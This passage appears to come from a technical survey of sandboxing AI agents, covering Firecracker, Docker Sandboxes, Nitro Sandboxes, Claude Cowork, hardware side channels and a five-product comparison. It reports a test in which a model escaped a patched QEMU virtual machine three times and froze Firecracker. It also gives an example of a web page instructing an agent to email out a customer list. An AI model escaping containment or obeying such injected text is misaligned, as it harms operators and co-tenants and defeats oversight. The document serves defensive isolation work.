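A companion program called the jailer puts Firecracker in a sandbox before the guest starts, so that an attacker who broke out of the guest and took control of Firecracker would still be confined.

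The jailer uses many of the same kernel features as a container. It gives Firecracker its own process IDs and network namespace, removes its special privileges, and restricts it to a directory containing little more than the program and its microVM's files. Because each microVM has its own Firecracker process, an attacker who took over one of these processes would have access to only one guest's memory and disk.

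The jailer also installs a seccomp filter that permits 24 system calls, with limits on their arguments, and 30 specific device requests through ioctl. This filter can be far stricter than Docker's default because it serves a single program whose required calls are known exactly. An attacker who took over the VMM would still need another flaw in the small part of the host kernel that the filter leaves reachable.

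The jailer doesn't protect the host from flaws in KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. An attacker who exploited such a flaw from inside a guest could gain control of the host without going through Firecracker. Processor flaws could also let an attacker bypass the jailer.

### Docker Sandboxes

Docker, the company that made containers popular, chose microVMs for its own agent product. It launched Docker Sandboxes in April 2026 for agents that run on developers' computers. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker has since added a version it hosts.

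Giving each agent its own microVM addresses a problem with coding agents, which often need to build and run containers themselves. Docker does this through a daemon, a background program with wide powers over the machine. If an operator lets an agent in a container send commands to the host's daemon, the agent can take over the host. The agent could instead run its own daemon inside the container, but that normally requires extra privileges that weaken the container's isolation.

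Docker's solution, described in *Why MicroVMs* (2026), is to give each agent a microVM with a private Docker daemon inside. The agent can then build images and start groups of containers as a human developer would. These containers share the guest's kernel, so they are only weakly isolated from each other. This is usually acceptable because they belong to the same agent and the same task.

Docker wrote a new VMM instead of using Firecracker because Firecracker needs Linux and KVM, and many developers work on macOS or Windows. The new VMM uses whichever hypervisor the operating system provides: Apple's Hypervisor framework, the Windows Hypervisor Platform or KVM. A developer with a MacBook therefore gets the same kind of sandbox as a colleague on Linux.

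Developers have had less time to find bugs in a new VMM than in Firecracker, which has run other people's code at AWS since 2018. Anthropic found that its own new code was the weakest part of its defences, which is a reason for some caution here. Docker's risk is smaller in one respect, because a flaw on a laptop exposes one developer, while a flaw in Lambda could expose many companies.

Docker also claims that its microVMs start so fast that "there is no tradeoff", but it offers no measurements. Docker's comparison covers full virtual machines, containers, lightweight sandboxes for web code and no sandbox at all. It leaves out gVisor, although Perot and Chen have run Docker inside gVisor. Their demonstration weakens the claim that an agent needs a virtual machine to use Docker safely, but it took some manual setup, which Docker's customers would probably rather avoid.

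### Nitro Sandboxes

AWS announced Nitro Sandboxes on November 9, 2026, for customers who already run containers on EC2, its service for renting virtual machines. AWS says they give each container "the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine". Kubernetes users turn them on with one line in the description of a pod, a group of containers that run together. AWS charges nothing beyond the price of the rented machine.

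A rented machine is already a virtual machine, so a customer who starts Firecracker on it is running one hypervisor inside another. This is called nested virtualization, and it is usually slower because many exits from the inner guest involve both hypervisors. AWS avoids it in Lambda by running Firecracker on physical machines.

Nitro Sandboxes avoid it another way. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM*, explains that the rented machine, called the parent, gives up some of its processors and memory to the sandbox. The sandbox runs beside the parent, and AWS's Nitro hypervisor separates the two as it separates different customers' machines. Cross (2026), in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*, adds that the sandbox and parent communicate over a local channel that doesn't use the network.

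A Nitro Sandbox relies on different software for isolation than Firecracker on an ordinary Linux host. With Firecracker, the host's kernel contains KVM and fully controls every guest. In a Nitro Sandbox, the parent's Linux kernel starts the sandbox and supplies its resources, but the Nitro hypervisor enforces the boundary. This hypervisor is small and mainly divides up processors and memory. The code for virtual networks and disks runs on separate computers inside the same case, so a bug there is less likely to expose the processors that run customers' work.

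InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) calls each sandbox a Firecracker microVM, whereas AWS's summary and Vaughan-Nichols's article attribute the sandboxes to the Nitro System. Either way, the sandbox is distinctive because it sits beside the parent.

Customers can choose between two modes. The isolated mode protects the parent and its other containers from the code in the sandbox, which is what most people want for an agent. The confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the people who administer the parent. In this mode, the hypervisor produces a signed statement of which software the sandbox is running. The customer can set AWS's key service to release a decryption key only if that statement matches the software they expect. An administrator who altered the software wouldn't get the key, because the statement would no longer match.

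Vaughan-Nichols argues that customers can trust the product because Nitro has been in use since 2017. That is a good reason to trust the hypervisor, but the software that creates and manages the sandboxes is new.

Nitro Sandboxes also have limits that rule out some uses. InfoQ reports that they can't access a graphics processor directly, that a customer can run at most five per virtual processor, and that they get only half the computing power on machines whose processor cores each run two threads. The last limit is probably meant to prevent side channels, which is why AWS turns off the second thread in its Firecracker machines.

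### Claude Cowork's two designs

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine runs on the hypervisor that Apple or Microsoft supplies with the operating system. The guest runs Linux and can access only the folders that the user or the product has connected to it.

The first version ran everything inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, the core of the harness. The loop ran as an ordinary Linux user, and nothing in its environment indicated that it was in a sandbox.

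Anthropic saw a security advantage in this. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a misleading instruction or a careless click can lead that program to make an exception. Cowork's first version had no such program, so a hijacked agent could ask for an exception, but nothing in the system could grant one.

Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in this design. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would remain in place if the agent gained full control of the guest. Anthropic deliberately kept the four inside the guest minimal because the outer layers provide the rest of the isolation.

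The weakness was that if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too, and the user got no response or explanation. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the user's own system and kept code execution in the virtual machine. Now, if the virtual machine crashes, Claude can still answer and help the user fix the problem.

Anthropic says the change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. This is reasonable if the main danger is the code that the agent runs. But the loop handles text from the model and results from the guest, both of which an attacker may influence, and a bug in it would now be on the user's side of the boundary. A program outside the guest also once again decides where each action runs. Hostile code in the guest, though, can no longer tamper directly with the loop,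 as it might have when both ran on the same kernel.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to inspect there and tended to break when its software changed. Some also had to communicate with programs on the user's computer, such as databases. The virtual machine no longer confines these servers. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user chooses to install, and lets a company's administrators decide which ones to allow.

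Cloud services can divide an agent in the same way. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic runs the model and the agent loop on its own servers, while a microVM in the customer's AWS account carries out the tool calls. The customer decides what software the microVM contains and what it can connect to. Because the loop runs on Anthropic's machines, a bug in it is mainly Anthropic's problem, but the customer still has to trust the instructions it sends.

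## The case that a virtual machine is not enough

Some engineers agree that a virtual machine isolates an agent better than a container does, but they wouldn't rely on it alone. Hypervisors and VMMs contain bugs, and language models have become good at finding bugs. Virtual machines on one host also share processor cores, caches and memory chips, and data can leak through this hardware even if the software has no bugs.

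### Bugs in hypervisors and VMMs

In a VM escape, code inside a guest takes control of the VMM or the host. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, gives two real examples from QEMU, one in its emulated graphics card and one in an emulated network card. The survey calls the hypervisor a single point of failure, because one escape can put every VM on the host at risk.

Finding such a bug used to take expertise that few people had, which gave operators some protection. That protection is now weaker. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that in an August test, OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped three times from an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine on a desktop Linux computer, even though the tester had installed every available update.

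Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the tester's explanation that such a machine has "simply too much attack surface", meaning code an attacker can cause to run. Even a virtual display adds some. A reader comments there that Paolo Bonzini, who helps maintain QEMU, said one of the bugs was in a feature needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. A microVM doesn't need that kind of feature, and Firecracker has a small fraction of QEMU's code.

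The tester also ran the model against Firecracker. According to a passage quoted in the same comments, the model used Linux kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in the newest version to freeze the machine, but it couldn't escape. The tester thought the model might have escaped with more time, but still considered Firecracker a much harder target.

The three escapes are therefore poor evidence that a model can break out of a minimal, fully patched microVM, and the failed attempt, a single trial with limited time, is equally poor evidence that it can't. The tester had also told a model with strong security skills to break out, which is closer to a worst case than to a coding agent's ordinary work. The freeze still matters, because on a shared server it could interrupt every tenant's work.

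Developers can use the same models to find bugs before attackers do. OpenAI and Trail of Bits run a project, Patch the Planet, that helps the maintainers of important open-source software do this. The approach should work best for a small VMM, which has less code to check and fewer old features to maintain. But it helps only the operators who install the fixes, and a fix can take time to reach them.

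### How shared hardware leaks data

A side channel reveals data indirectly, often through the time an operation takes. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. Without this clue, guessing a password of eight lowercase letters could take 26⁸ attempts, or about 209 billion. With precise timing, an attacker could find one letter at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 attempts.

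A processor core keeps recently used data in a cache, which it can read faster than main memory. A program that times its own reads can sometimes infer what another program on the same core has been doing.

Speculative execution makes these leaks more serious. When a program checks a condition, such as whether a user may read a record, the processor predicts the answer and starts on the next steps before the check is complete. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded steps may already have changed the contents of the cache or of smaller buffers in the core. An attacker can sometimes work out secret data from those changes. Researchers disclosed the first flaws of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in 2018.

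A virtual machine's second set of page tables doesn't prevent all leaks between guests. The tables control which memory a guest's instructions may read, but guests that take turns on a core share its buffers and the records it uses to make predictions. One guest's activity can therefore affect the processor's predictions for the next.

Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) lets one core run two threads (streams of instructions) at the same time, and the threads share most of the core's internal parts. Without SMT, the host can clear the buffers whenever a core switches from one guest to another. But two guests running as threads on the same core may use the same buffers at once, so there is no switch at which to clear them.

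Memory chips have a different weakness, called Rowhammer. They store data as electric charges in tightly packed rows, and accessing one row very frequently can change bits in the rows beside it, which may belong to another guest. Page tables can't prevent this, because the attacker only accesses memory it is allowed to use.

Containers share the same hardware, so none of this is a reason to prefer them. Flatcar, a version of Linux for servers, advises operators to turn off SMT on affected Intel processors if the physical machine runs untrusted code, whether or not that code is in a virtual machine.

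### Firecracker's advice to host operators

Firecracker leaves most of these defences to the host. An older version of Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* tells operators who serve several tenants to turn off SMT and check that Linux's defences against Spectre and Meltdown are active. On affected Intel processors, they should also have the host clear a core's cache before that core runs a guest. A later revision says Firecracker can't fix many of these problems. Manwaring's *Add back guidance to disable SMT* tells operators to follow the latest Linux documentation, because researchers regularly find new leaks, and keeps the advice to turn off SMT wherever tenants need separation.

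Turning off SMT can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, according to *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, 2023). Flatcar leaves SMT on by default for this reason, and recommends a setting that turns it off only on processors with a known flaw that requires it. That setting spares many operators the loss but gives no protection against flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

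To defend against Rowhammer, Firecracker's guidance recommends DDR4 memory with target row refresh, which recharges rows at risk from heavy use of their neighbours, and error-correcting code, which repairs small errors. Operators with older DDR3 memory can use a related method, but it slows the machine down. The guidance also recommends turning off swapping, which moves memory to disk when a host runs short, because a guest's data could remain on the disk.

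### What the Firecracker study found

Weissman and colleagues tested whether this guidance was sufficient. They ran known attacks on a server with an Intel Skylake processor, both between ordinary processes and between Firecracker microVMs. The table shows the results for attacks between two microVMs.

| Source of the leak | With SMT on | With SMT off | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data left in a core's internal buffers | Leaked | Some variants still leaked | SMT off, with the host's kernel also clearing the buffers |
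| A wrong prediction about whether a condition holds | Leaked | Leaked | None of the recommended settings |
| A wrong prediction about where a jump leads | Leaked | No leak | SMT off |
| A wrong prediction about where a function returns | No leak | No leak | Linux's default defences |

One leak from the buffers appeared between microVMs but not between ordinary processes on the same server. Weissman and colleagues think the virtual machine's extra handling of memory addresses probably caused it. Turning off SMT didn't stop the leak. A kernel setting did, and most versions of Linux enable it by default, but AWS's guidance didn't mention it.

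The study concluded that Firecracker adds almost nothing to the protection that the processor and the two kernels provide. The results were better for the host, since Linux's defences probably protect the host's kernel when a guest exits. AWS replied that its own services were safe because they had further protections, but it agreed that Firecracker doesn't provide this kind of security by itself and planned to update its guidance.

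These tests are stronger evidence about the hardware than about practical attacks. For the tests of wrong predictions between microVMs, the researchers switched off a standard defence that randomises memory addresses and used programs written to demonstrate the leaks. They also tested only one old processor model.

### Leaks and fixes since 2025

Later research left less doubt that such attacks can work in practice. In August 2025, *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, disclosed an attack that combined a processor flaw from 2018 with a hypervisor weakness that seemed harmless by itself. The researchers rented virtual machines on Google Cloud as ordinary customers would, with Google's permission and on hosts that held no other customer's data. They used one virtual machine to obtain the private key of a web server in another. The attack succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts and took about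 14 hours on average. It also succeeded in all ten attempts on a host deliberately kept busy.

Google had already protected its hosts against the 2018 flaw by clearing the cache between guests and using core scheduling, which allows only mutually trusted guests to run on a core at the same time. Neither measure fully separates a guest from the hypervisor, which has to run on the same cores. Google's monitoring didn't detect the attack.

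On AWS, the same attack revealed some harmless data about the host but nothing from other guests. AWS's hypervisor doesn't keep guests' memory in its own page tables, so the attack couldn't make it load their data. Saidi says in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that guest data on AWS's Nitro System was not at risk. The researchers' tests support this, though they didn't check every place where the hypervisor might hold a guest's data.

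*A Secret-Free Hypervisor* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a general version of this defence. It argued that fixing each new leak separately is slow and doesn't last, and that a hypervisor should instead have no access to secrets. Google has since adopted a related method on its affected processors. The hypervisor can normally access only part of memory and switches to full access only when it needs sensitive data, so the host can limit its slowest defences to those moments.

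The second leak, VMScape, let a malicious guest read secrets, such as encryption keys, from the memory of a VMM like QEMU. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed it in September 2025, and *Re: CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (Solar Designer, 2025) summarises their findings. All of AMD's Zen processors were vulnerable, as were several generations of Intel's.

NVD's *CVE-2025-40300 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, says that earlier defences protected KVM and the rest of the host's kernel but not the VMM, which is an ordinary process. Linux now clears the processor's prediction records after a guest exits and before the VMM runs. It skips this step if KVM handles the exit alone, which limits the slowdown. TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* reports that the researchers measured a negligible slowdown. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE*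 (2025) confirms that clearing the records works on all its affected processors, and lists methods that may be faster on some of them.

VMScape was demonstrated on QEMU, but Firecracker also runs as an ordinary process on a KVM host, so its operators have good reason to install the same fix. Hosts with SMT may need another setting to stop one thread from influencing the other's branch predictions. Xen was not vulnerable, partly because it passes guest requests to device code differently.

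### Separate cores and separate hosts

An operator can avoid many of these leaks by never letting two tenants use the same core. AWS does this for most of the virtual machines it rents on EC2. A c5.4xlarge machine, for example, has 16 virtual processors, which are two threads on each of eight physical cores. AWS reserves those cores for one customer for as long as the machine runs. Even its smallest machines get a whole core, so two customers never share a core's threads or its first two levels of cache at the same time. Some machines still share a larger cache further from the cores.

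AWS also offers cheaper virtual machines that take turns on the same cores. When a core switches from one virtual machine to another, the hypervisor clears what the previous one left in it. Customers who don't want to share any processor or memory can pay for Dedicated Instances or Dedicated Hosts, which keep other customers off the physical machine.

Giving each agent its own core would waste much of a server. A 64-core server could hold at most 64 agents, even if most were waiting for the model to reply. AWS wanted to fit thousands of Lambda functions on one machine, which is possible only if they take turns on the cores. Operators can save capacity by reserving cores or hosts for each tenant instead of each agent. One tenant's agents could still leak data to each other, but not to another tenant's.

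*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of agent sandboxes, does not cover processor leaks because it assumes that a single tenant operates the machine. That is reasonable for a company that runs only its own agents and gives them all access to the same data, but less so if one agent handles payroll records while another reads public web pages.

A stricter design would give the hypervisor its own cores as well. Hertogh and colleagues say this would have stopped their attack, but Quarantine, the proposal they cite, doesn't report performance with more than one virtual machine.

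### Smaller hypervisors and extra layers

Reducing the amount of trusted code makes escapes less likely and mathematical proof more practical. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of AWS's hypervisor that controls all access to guests' memory, processor state and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through this component and can't access customers' data directly.

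AWS has proved that the component keeps each guest's data private and unaltered and contains no memory errors. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Unlike testing, which tries particular cases, it covers every possible case that meets its assumptions. One assumption is that the hardware works correctly, so the proof doesn't rule out new processor flaws. The component is available only on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processors.

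Extra layers help when an attacker needs a different flaw to get through each one. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of escaping a microVM and a 1% chance of then escaping the sandbox around its VMM. If the two chances are independent, the attacker gets through both once in 10,000 attempts on average. Firecracker and its jailer are not fully independent, since a flaw in KVM could defeat both. An operator could also run gVisor inside the guest, so an agent's code would have to escape gVisor before it could attack the guest's kernel.

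Layers can also interact badly, as in the leak that appeared only between microVMs, and they add software to update. Firecracker's guidance includes one simple extra layer, running each VMM under its own user ID, so an attacker who escaped one jail would still lack permission to open other microVMs' files.

Other precautions limit what an attacker can do in the time available. The Trail of Bits tester recommends minimal permissions, active monitoring, a time limit for each agent and a fresh environment for each use. A limit of one hour would have ended a typical run of the Google Cloud attack long before it found the key. An attacker who started again in a new environment might also be on a different host, and would have to repeat the work.

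### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine protects the guest from the host. An ordinary hypervisor can read all of a guest's memory, so an agent's owner has to trust the cloud provider and its staff. With technologies such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host's software can't obtain. The processor decrypts the data for the guest, but an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The customer can also request a signed statement identifying the guest's software, as in the confidential mode of Nitro Sandboxes.

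AWS says it always encrypts memory on its newer processors, but only virtual machines with SEV-SNP enabled each have their own key. A single key for the whole computer protects against someone who steals the memory chips, but it doesn't stop a compromised hypervisor from reading a guest's memory. To keep out curious staff, AWS relies on the design of its Nitro hosts, which it says have no mechanism for anyone to log in or read a customer's memory (AWS, 2026). Customers still have to trust that design, whereas a confidential virtual machine moves much of that trust to the maker of the processor.

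Confidential virtual machines can have flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reviews the software that enforces TDX's protections. The reviewers reported bugs to Intel, including code that looked vulnerable to Spectre. They tried to exploit one of these weaknesses and failed, because the processor stops its speculative work when it enters a guest. They still recommended reducing the amount of code an attacker can reach.

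Memory encryption doesn't protect a guest's disk, which needs its own encryption. In October 2025, Trail of Bits disclosed flaws in how several confidential computing systems used a common disk-encryption format. Someone with access to the disks could extract confidential data or change the disks' contents.

Encryption also can't stop an agent from misusing its own access, because the agent runs inside the guest, where the processor decrypts whatever it reads. If an agent may read a customer list and send email, instructions on a malicious web page could cause it to email the list to a stranger. Encryption may make this misuse harder to notice, because security software on the host can't read the guest's memory.

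Agents can do more damage as companies give them more access. In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give the model enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access is now routine. Anthropic believes that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that each failure could do more harm. In its deployment guide, it advises operators to give an agent only the capabilities its task requires and to keep credentials and other sensitive resources outside the agent's environment.

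## How much of the host untrusted code can reach

Supporters of microVMs assume that a separate kernel keeps hostile code away from most of the host, while supporters of gVisor think a user-space kernel can do nearly as well. *AI Code Sandboxes* (George Andronchik and Pavel Lokhmakov, May 2026) tests both ideas on five products. The results favour putting a second kernel of some kind between the agent and the host, but they don't clearly favour a virtual machine over gVisor.

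### Five products on one server

Three of the five products use microVMs, each with a different VMM. E2B uses Firecracker, arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor, and microsandbox uses libkrun, a lightweight VMM that developers can build into other programs. The fourth is gVisor. The fifth, Daytona, runs containers with runc, Docker's default program for creating them.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran all five on the same physical Linux server and created each sandbox with its default settings. If those settings weakened isolation, they reported the weakness instead of correcting it. Testing the defaults helps someone choosing a product, but it makes the study a less reliable comparison of containers and microVMs in general. Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's system call filter and several other protections. A container with Docker's usual settings would probably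 have done better.

| Product (engine) | Different host system calls, light and heavy load | System calls the filter allows | Host details leaked, out of 28 | Risky kernel features reachable, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 5 and 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 1 | 12 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | 13 and 13 | 55 | 0 | 7 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 22 and 25 | No filter | 0 | 11 |
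| gVisor | 33 and 41 | 84 | 2 | 5 |
| Daytona (runc) | 57 and 62 | No filter | 10 | 11 |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't combine these columns into one score, because operators have different priorities. The columns also measure different things, and the last one is easy to misread.

### Calls to the host's kernel

For the light load, the researchers ran a command that prints a line of text 100 times. For the heavy load, they started Python 100 times and loaded two large data-analysis libraries. They then counted how many different system calls reached the host's kernel from the VMM, gVisor's Sentry or the container.

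The microVM products made the fewest kinds of call. Firecracker made the same 13 under both loads, because the guest's kernel did the extra work. The heavy load added three kinds of call for each of the other two microVM products, eight for gVisor, and five for the container.

These programs were harmless, though, whereas a hostile program would choose its calls to cause trouble. In a container, it can make any call the filter allows, with almost any arguments. Docker's default filter allowed 361 calls outright when Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked it in May 2026, and Daytona had no filter. In a microVM, the agent's code can't make calls to the host's kernel. It would first have to take over the VMM, and Firecracker's filter would then limit it to 55 calls. An attacker who took over gVisor's Sentry could make 84. This comparison is better evidence for using a second kernel than the difference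 between 13 calls and 62, because it covers what an attacker could do rather than what ordinary work requires.

Both filters have become looser over time. Agache and colleagues reported 24 permitted calls for Firecracker in 2020. In the same year, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift counted 36 for Firecracker and 53 for gVisor using its own network code, in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*. New features often need new calls, so an operator can't assume that a small set of permitted calls will stay small.

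A microVM doesn't always come with a system-call filter. Microsandbox had none, so an attacker who took over its VMM could try any system call on the host. The researchers concluded from its source code that an operator could add a filter without modifying the product, but they didn't test whether Microsandbox would still run with one. Daytona's source code ruled out five of the seven Linux protections they looked for, mostly because Daytona uses privileged mode.

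Counting system calls also leaves out much of what a hostile guest can reach. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021) explains that a VMM controls KVM through a single general-purpose call, ioctl. Many different operations therefore count as one call. When a guest causes a VM exit, KVM's code runs without any system call, so the count misses the part of the host's kernel that a guest can reach most directly.

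It also misses the VMM's own code, which a hostile guest would usually attack first. Cloud Hypervisor made fewer kinds of call than Firecracker, but van Rijn and Rellermeyer counted 16 emulated devices in it and 7 in Firecracker.

### What the sandbox reveals about the host

Each of the 28 probes read one detail about the machine, such as its processor model or its list of disks. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted a leak when the sandbox returned the host's real value. An attacker can use such details to choose an attack, since the versions of the kernel and the processor's internal software suggest which fixes are missing. The probes didn't test for leaks of other customers' data.

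The container's ten leaks included the kernel version, the amount of memory and the disks' serial numbers. Most of them occur because the container shares the host's kernel, which exposes details of the machine. A few disk results also depended on the server's earlier activity, so the total could vary slightly between runs.

The leaks from the other products should be easier to fix. Arrakis exposed the processor's real name because of a setting that an operator can change. gVisor exposed the host's total memory and the server's model name because the Sentry didn't yet supply its own values for them. A difference of one or two leaks is therefore weak evidence about which design isolates better, but the gap between two and ten reflects the shared kernel.

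### Fourteen risky kernel features

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also chose 14 kernel features with a history of security flaws and tested whether a program in each sandbox could reach them. gVisor exposed the fewest, with 5. Firecracker exposed 7, microsandbox exposed as many as the privileged container, and arrakis exposed one more than that. These results seem to contradict the system call counts, and could suggest that two of the three microVM products are no safer than a badly configured container.

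The products don't all expose the same kernel, so their scores alone don't show how much of the host untrusted code can reach. Microsandbox and Daytona both score 11, but only Daytona's 11 are features of the host's kernel. The researchers counted a feature as reachable if a kernel accepted the request and passed it to the code responsible, and they warn that reachable doesn't mean exploitable. If one of these features had a flaw that gave an attacker control of the Linux kernel, an attacker in Daytona would control the host and every container on it. In microsandbox, the attacker would control one guest and would still have to break through libkrun or KVM to reach the host. In gVisor, the Sentry would answer the request with its own code, which is unlikely to have the same flaw.

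Firecracker's fairly low number is more likely due to how much privilege the program has inside the guest than to Firecracker's strict filter, which is the researchers' explanation. The filter applies to the Firecracker process on the host, not to the calls that a program makes to the guest's kernel. By default, arrakis and microsandbox run the agent's code as root, which can use far more of a kernel than an ordinary user can. E2B's image places tighter limits on ordinary users.

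The count is still useful as an indication of how easily an agent's code could take over its own guest. This is often the first step in an escape, because code that controls the guest's kernel can send any request to the VMM. If the code already runs as root, the guest's kernel adds little protection, so nearly all of it has to come from the VMM, KVM and the defenses around them.

Arrakis's default image lets a guest start its own virtual machines, which gives the guest access to more of the host's KVM. Operators should turn this feature off if their agents don't need it.

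### How much kernel code runs

Anjali and colleagues tried a more direct measurement in 2020, recording which lines of the host's kernel ran while each system did four kinds of work: calculation, network traffic, memory allocation and writing files. Each test lasted ten minutes, and they excluded the code that an idle machine runs.

An ordinary Linux process ran 63,163 of the roughly 806,000 lines in the tested kernel. Firecracker ran 77,392, containers 90,595 and gVisor 91,161. Firecracker ran about 15% less host kernel code than containers did, while gVisor ran slightly more. Those differences are much smaller than you would expect from the system call counts.

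A virtual machine replaces some of the host code that a container uses with other host code. In the network test, Firecracker ran about 12,000 lines of the host kernel's network code, compared with about 20,000 for containers, because the guest's kernel handled much of the networking. But in the calculation test, Firecracker ran about 6,000 lines of KVM code that containers hardly used.

gVisor had a different problem. It handles most of a program's requests itself, but in doing so it used many of the same parts of the host's kernel as a container, only less often. For example, one memory function ran over a million times for containers, about 5,400 times for gVisor and about 3,700 times for Firecracker. Running a piece of code less often probably saves time, but an attacker may need to reach a flaw only once.

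These results are evidence against the idea that adding a second kernel leaves most of the host's kernel unused, but they don't show how much of it hostile code can reach. An agent's program that calls the host's kernel directly chooses the arguments and can look for unusual cases, whereas the Sentry and Firecracker call the same functions in a limited number of ways. Anjali and colleagues accept that their tests give only a hint about security. The software they tested is also old, and gVisor has since changed its default way of intercepting system calls.

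A later study by Van Rijn and Rellermeyer ranked the systems differently. They traced calls to functions in the host's kernel and gave more weight to functions that attackers seemed likely to exploit. Firecracker scored worst of the systems they tested, well behind ordinary containers, while Cloud Hypervisor had one of the best scores. They suspected that Cloud Hypervisor did well partly because it was unfinished. They acknowledged that their score ignores layers, so a function behind a VMM and a filter counts the same as one that a program can call directly. Since the two studies disagree about Firecracker, neither is a good basis for choosing or rejecting it.

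### Published flaws

Another approach is to count known flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched public records for the 24 months to May 20, 2026. They also checked how each project uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of generated input to find bugs.

| Engine | Published flaws | Flaws that might let code affect the host | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 18 tests, not run routinely |
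| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuous, with public results |
| runc | 4 | 4 | 2 tests, run by an outside service |

The third column excludes flaws that only reveal information. The three flaws in the microVM engines that might let code affect the host all appeared in 2026. Nobody had publicly shown that either of the two in Firecracker could give an attacker full control of the host. Even so, these flaws make older assurances look out of date, such as the statement in MIT's lecture notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025) that researchers find a way out of a virtual machine less than once a year.

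Over the same 24 months, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws, too many for the researchers to classify. Most are probably useless for escaping a container, but any that an ordinary program can trigger may endanger every container on the machine.

For example, a flaw disclosed in 2026 affected nearly every Linux system released since 2017. E2B warns that code in one container could use it to affect every other tenant on the host, but says its microVMs were not affected. It has an interest in saying so, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov agree that flaws of this kind reach a microVM only through its guest kernel.

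Libkrun's zero is the least informative number in the table. It could mean that libkrun has few bugs, its developers fix them without announcing them, or hardly anyone has looked. Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider the third most likely. Libkrun has about 72,000 lines of code and far fewer followers than Firecracker, and they found no public fuzzing and no academic study of its security. An operator who picks libkrun for its clean record may be choosing the least examined engine.

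Differences in how projects publish flaws also distort the totals. gVisor's developers usually announce a flaw months after fixing it, and bugs that their fuzzer catches may never be made public. AWS may well test Firecracker privately. Only one of Cloud Hypervisor's published flaws might allow an escape. Its developers had written a fuzzing test for the part of the program that contained this flaw, but their automatic checks only confirmed that the test compiled, and an outside researcher found the flaw by hand.

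### Products with old engines

A fix protects an operator only after it reaches the product they use. In the 24 months, Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc released every fix on the day the flaw became public. For gVisor's four flaws published since 2023, users who kept up with new versions had the fix 165 to 458 days before the announcement.

Some products passed these fixes on slowly. In May 2026, arrakis still used a version of Cloud Hypervisor it had adopted 471 days earlier. Cloud Hypervisor had since released 12 newer versions, with fixes for both of its published flaws. E2B's software for customers who run their own servers had used the same version of Firecracker by default for 399 days, and it had lacked the fix for a serious flaw for at least 44 days. The researchers couldn't tell which version E2B used in its own cloud.

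Daytona, the product with the weakest isolation, had all the published fixes for its engine because its normal installation gets runc from a current version of Docker. gVisor was also current, and microsandbox updated libkrun every one to three months. Two products with stronger isolation than Daytona lacked some of the published fixes for their engines.

These update delays may matter more to an operator than a difference of a few system calls. A microVM with a known, unpatched escape vulnerability could be a worse choice than a fully updated gVisor. The delays come from the companies' update policies, though, not from the microVM design. An operator can fix the problem by checking which engine version a product includes and replacing it when necessary.

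### What would settle the dispute

The strongest conclusion from these studies is that an agent's code should not make system calls directly to a kernel that other tenants use. Firecracker and gVisor both prevent this, but the evidence for choosing between them is much weaker. Firecracker made fewer kinds of host call and had a stricter filter, while gVisor had no published escape in the two years and had much better public fuzzing.

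Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed a single tenant, so they left out side channels and attacks by one tenant on another. Those omissions could change a decision, because *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports that storage shared between containers or virtual machines can leak information.

They did not test any sandbox based on bubblewrap or Seatbelt, although many coding agents use such sandboxes. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for macOS, acknowledges that a fair comparison with Seatbelt would need a separate study.

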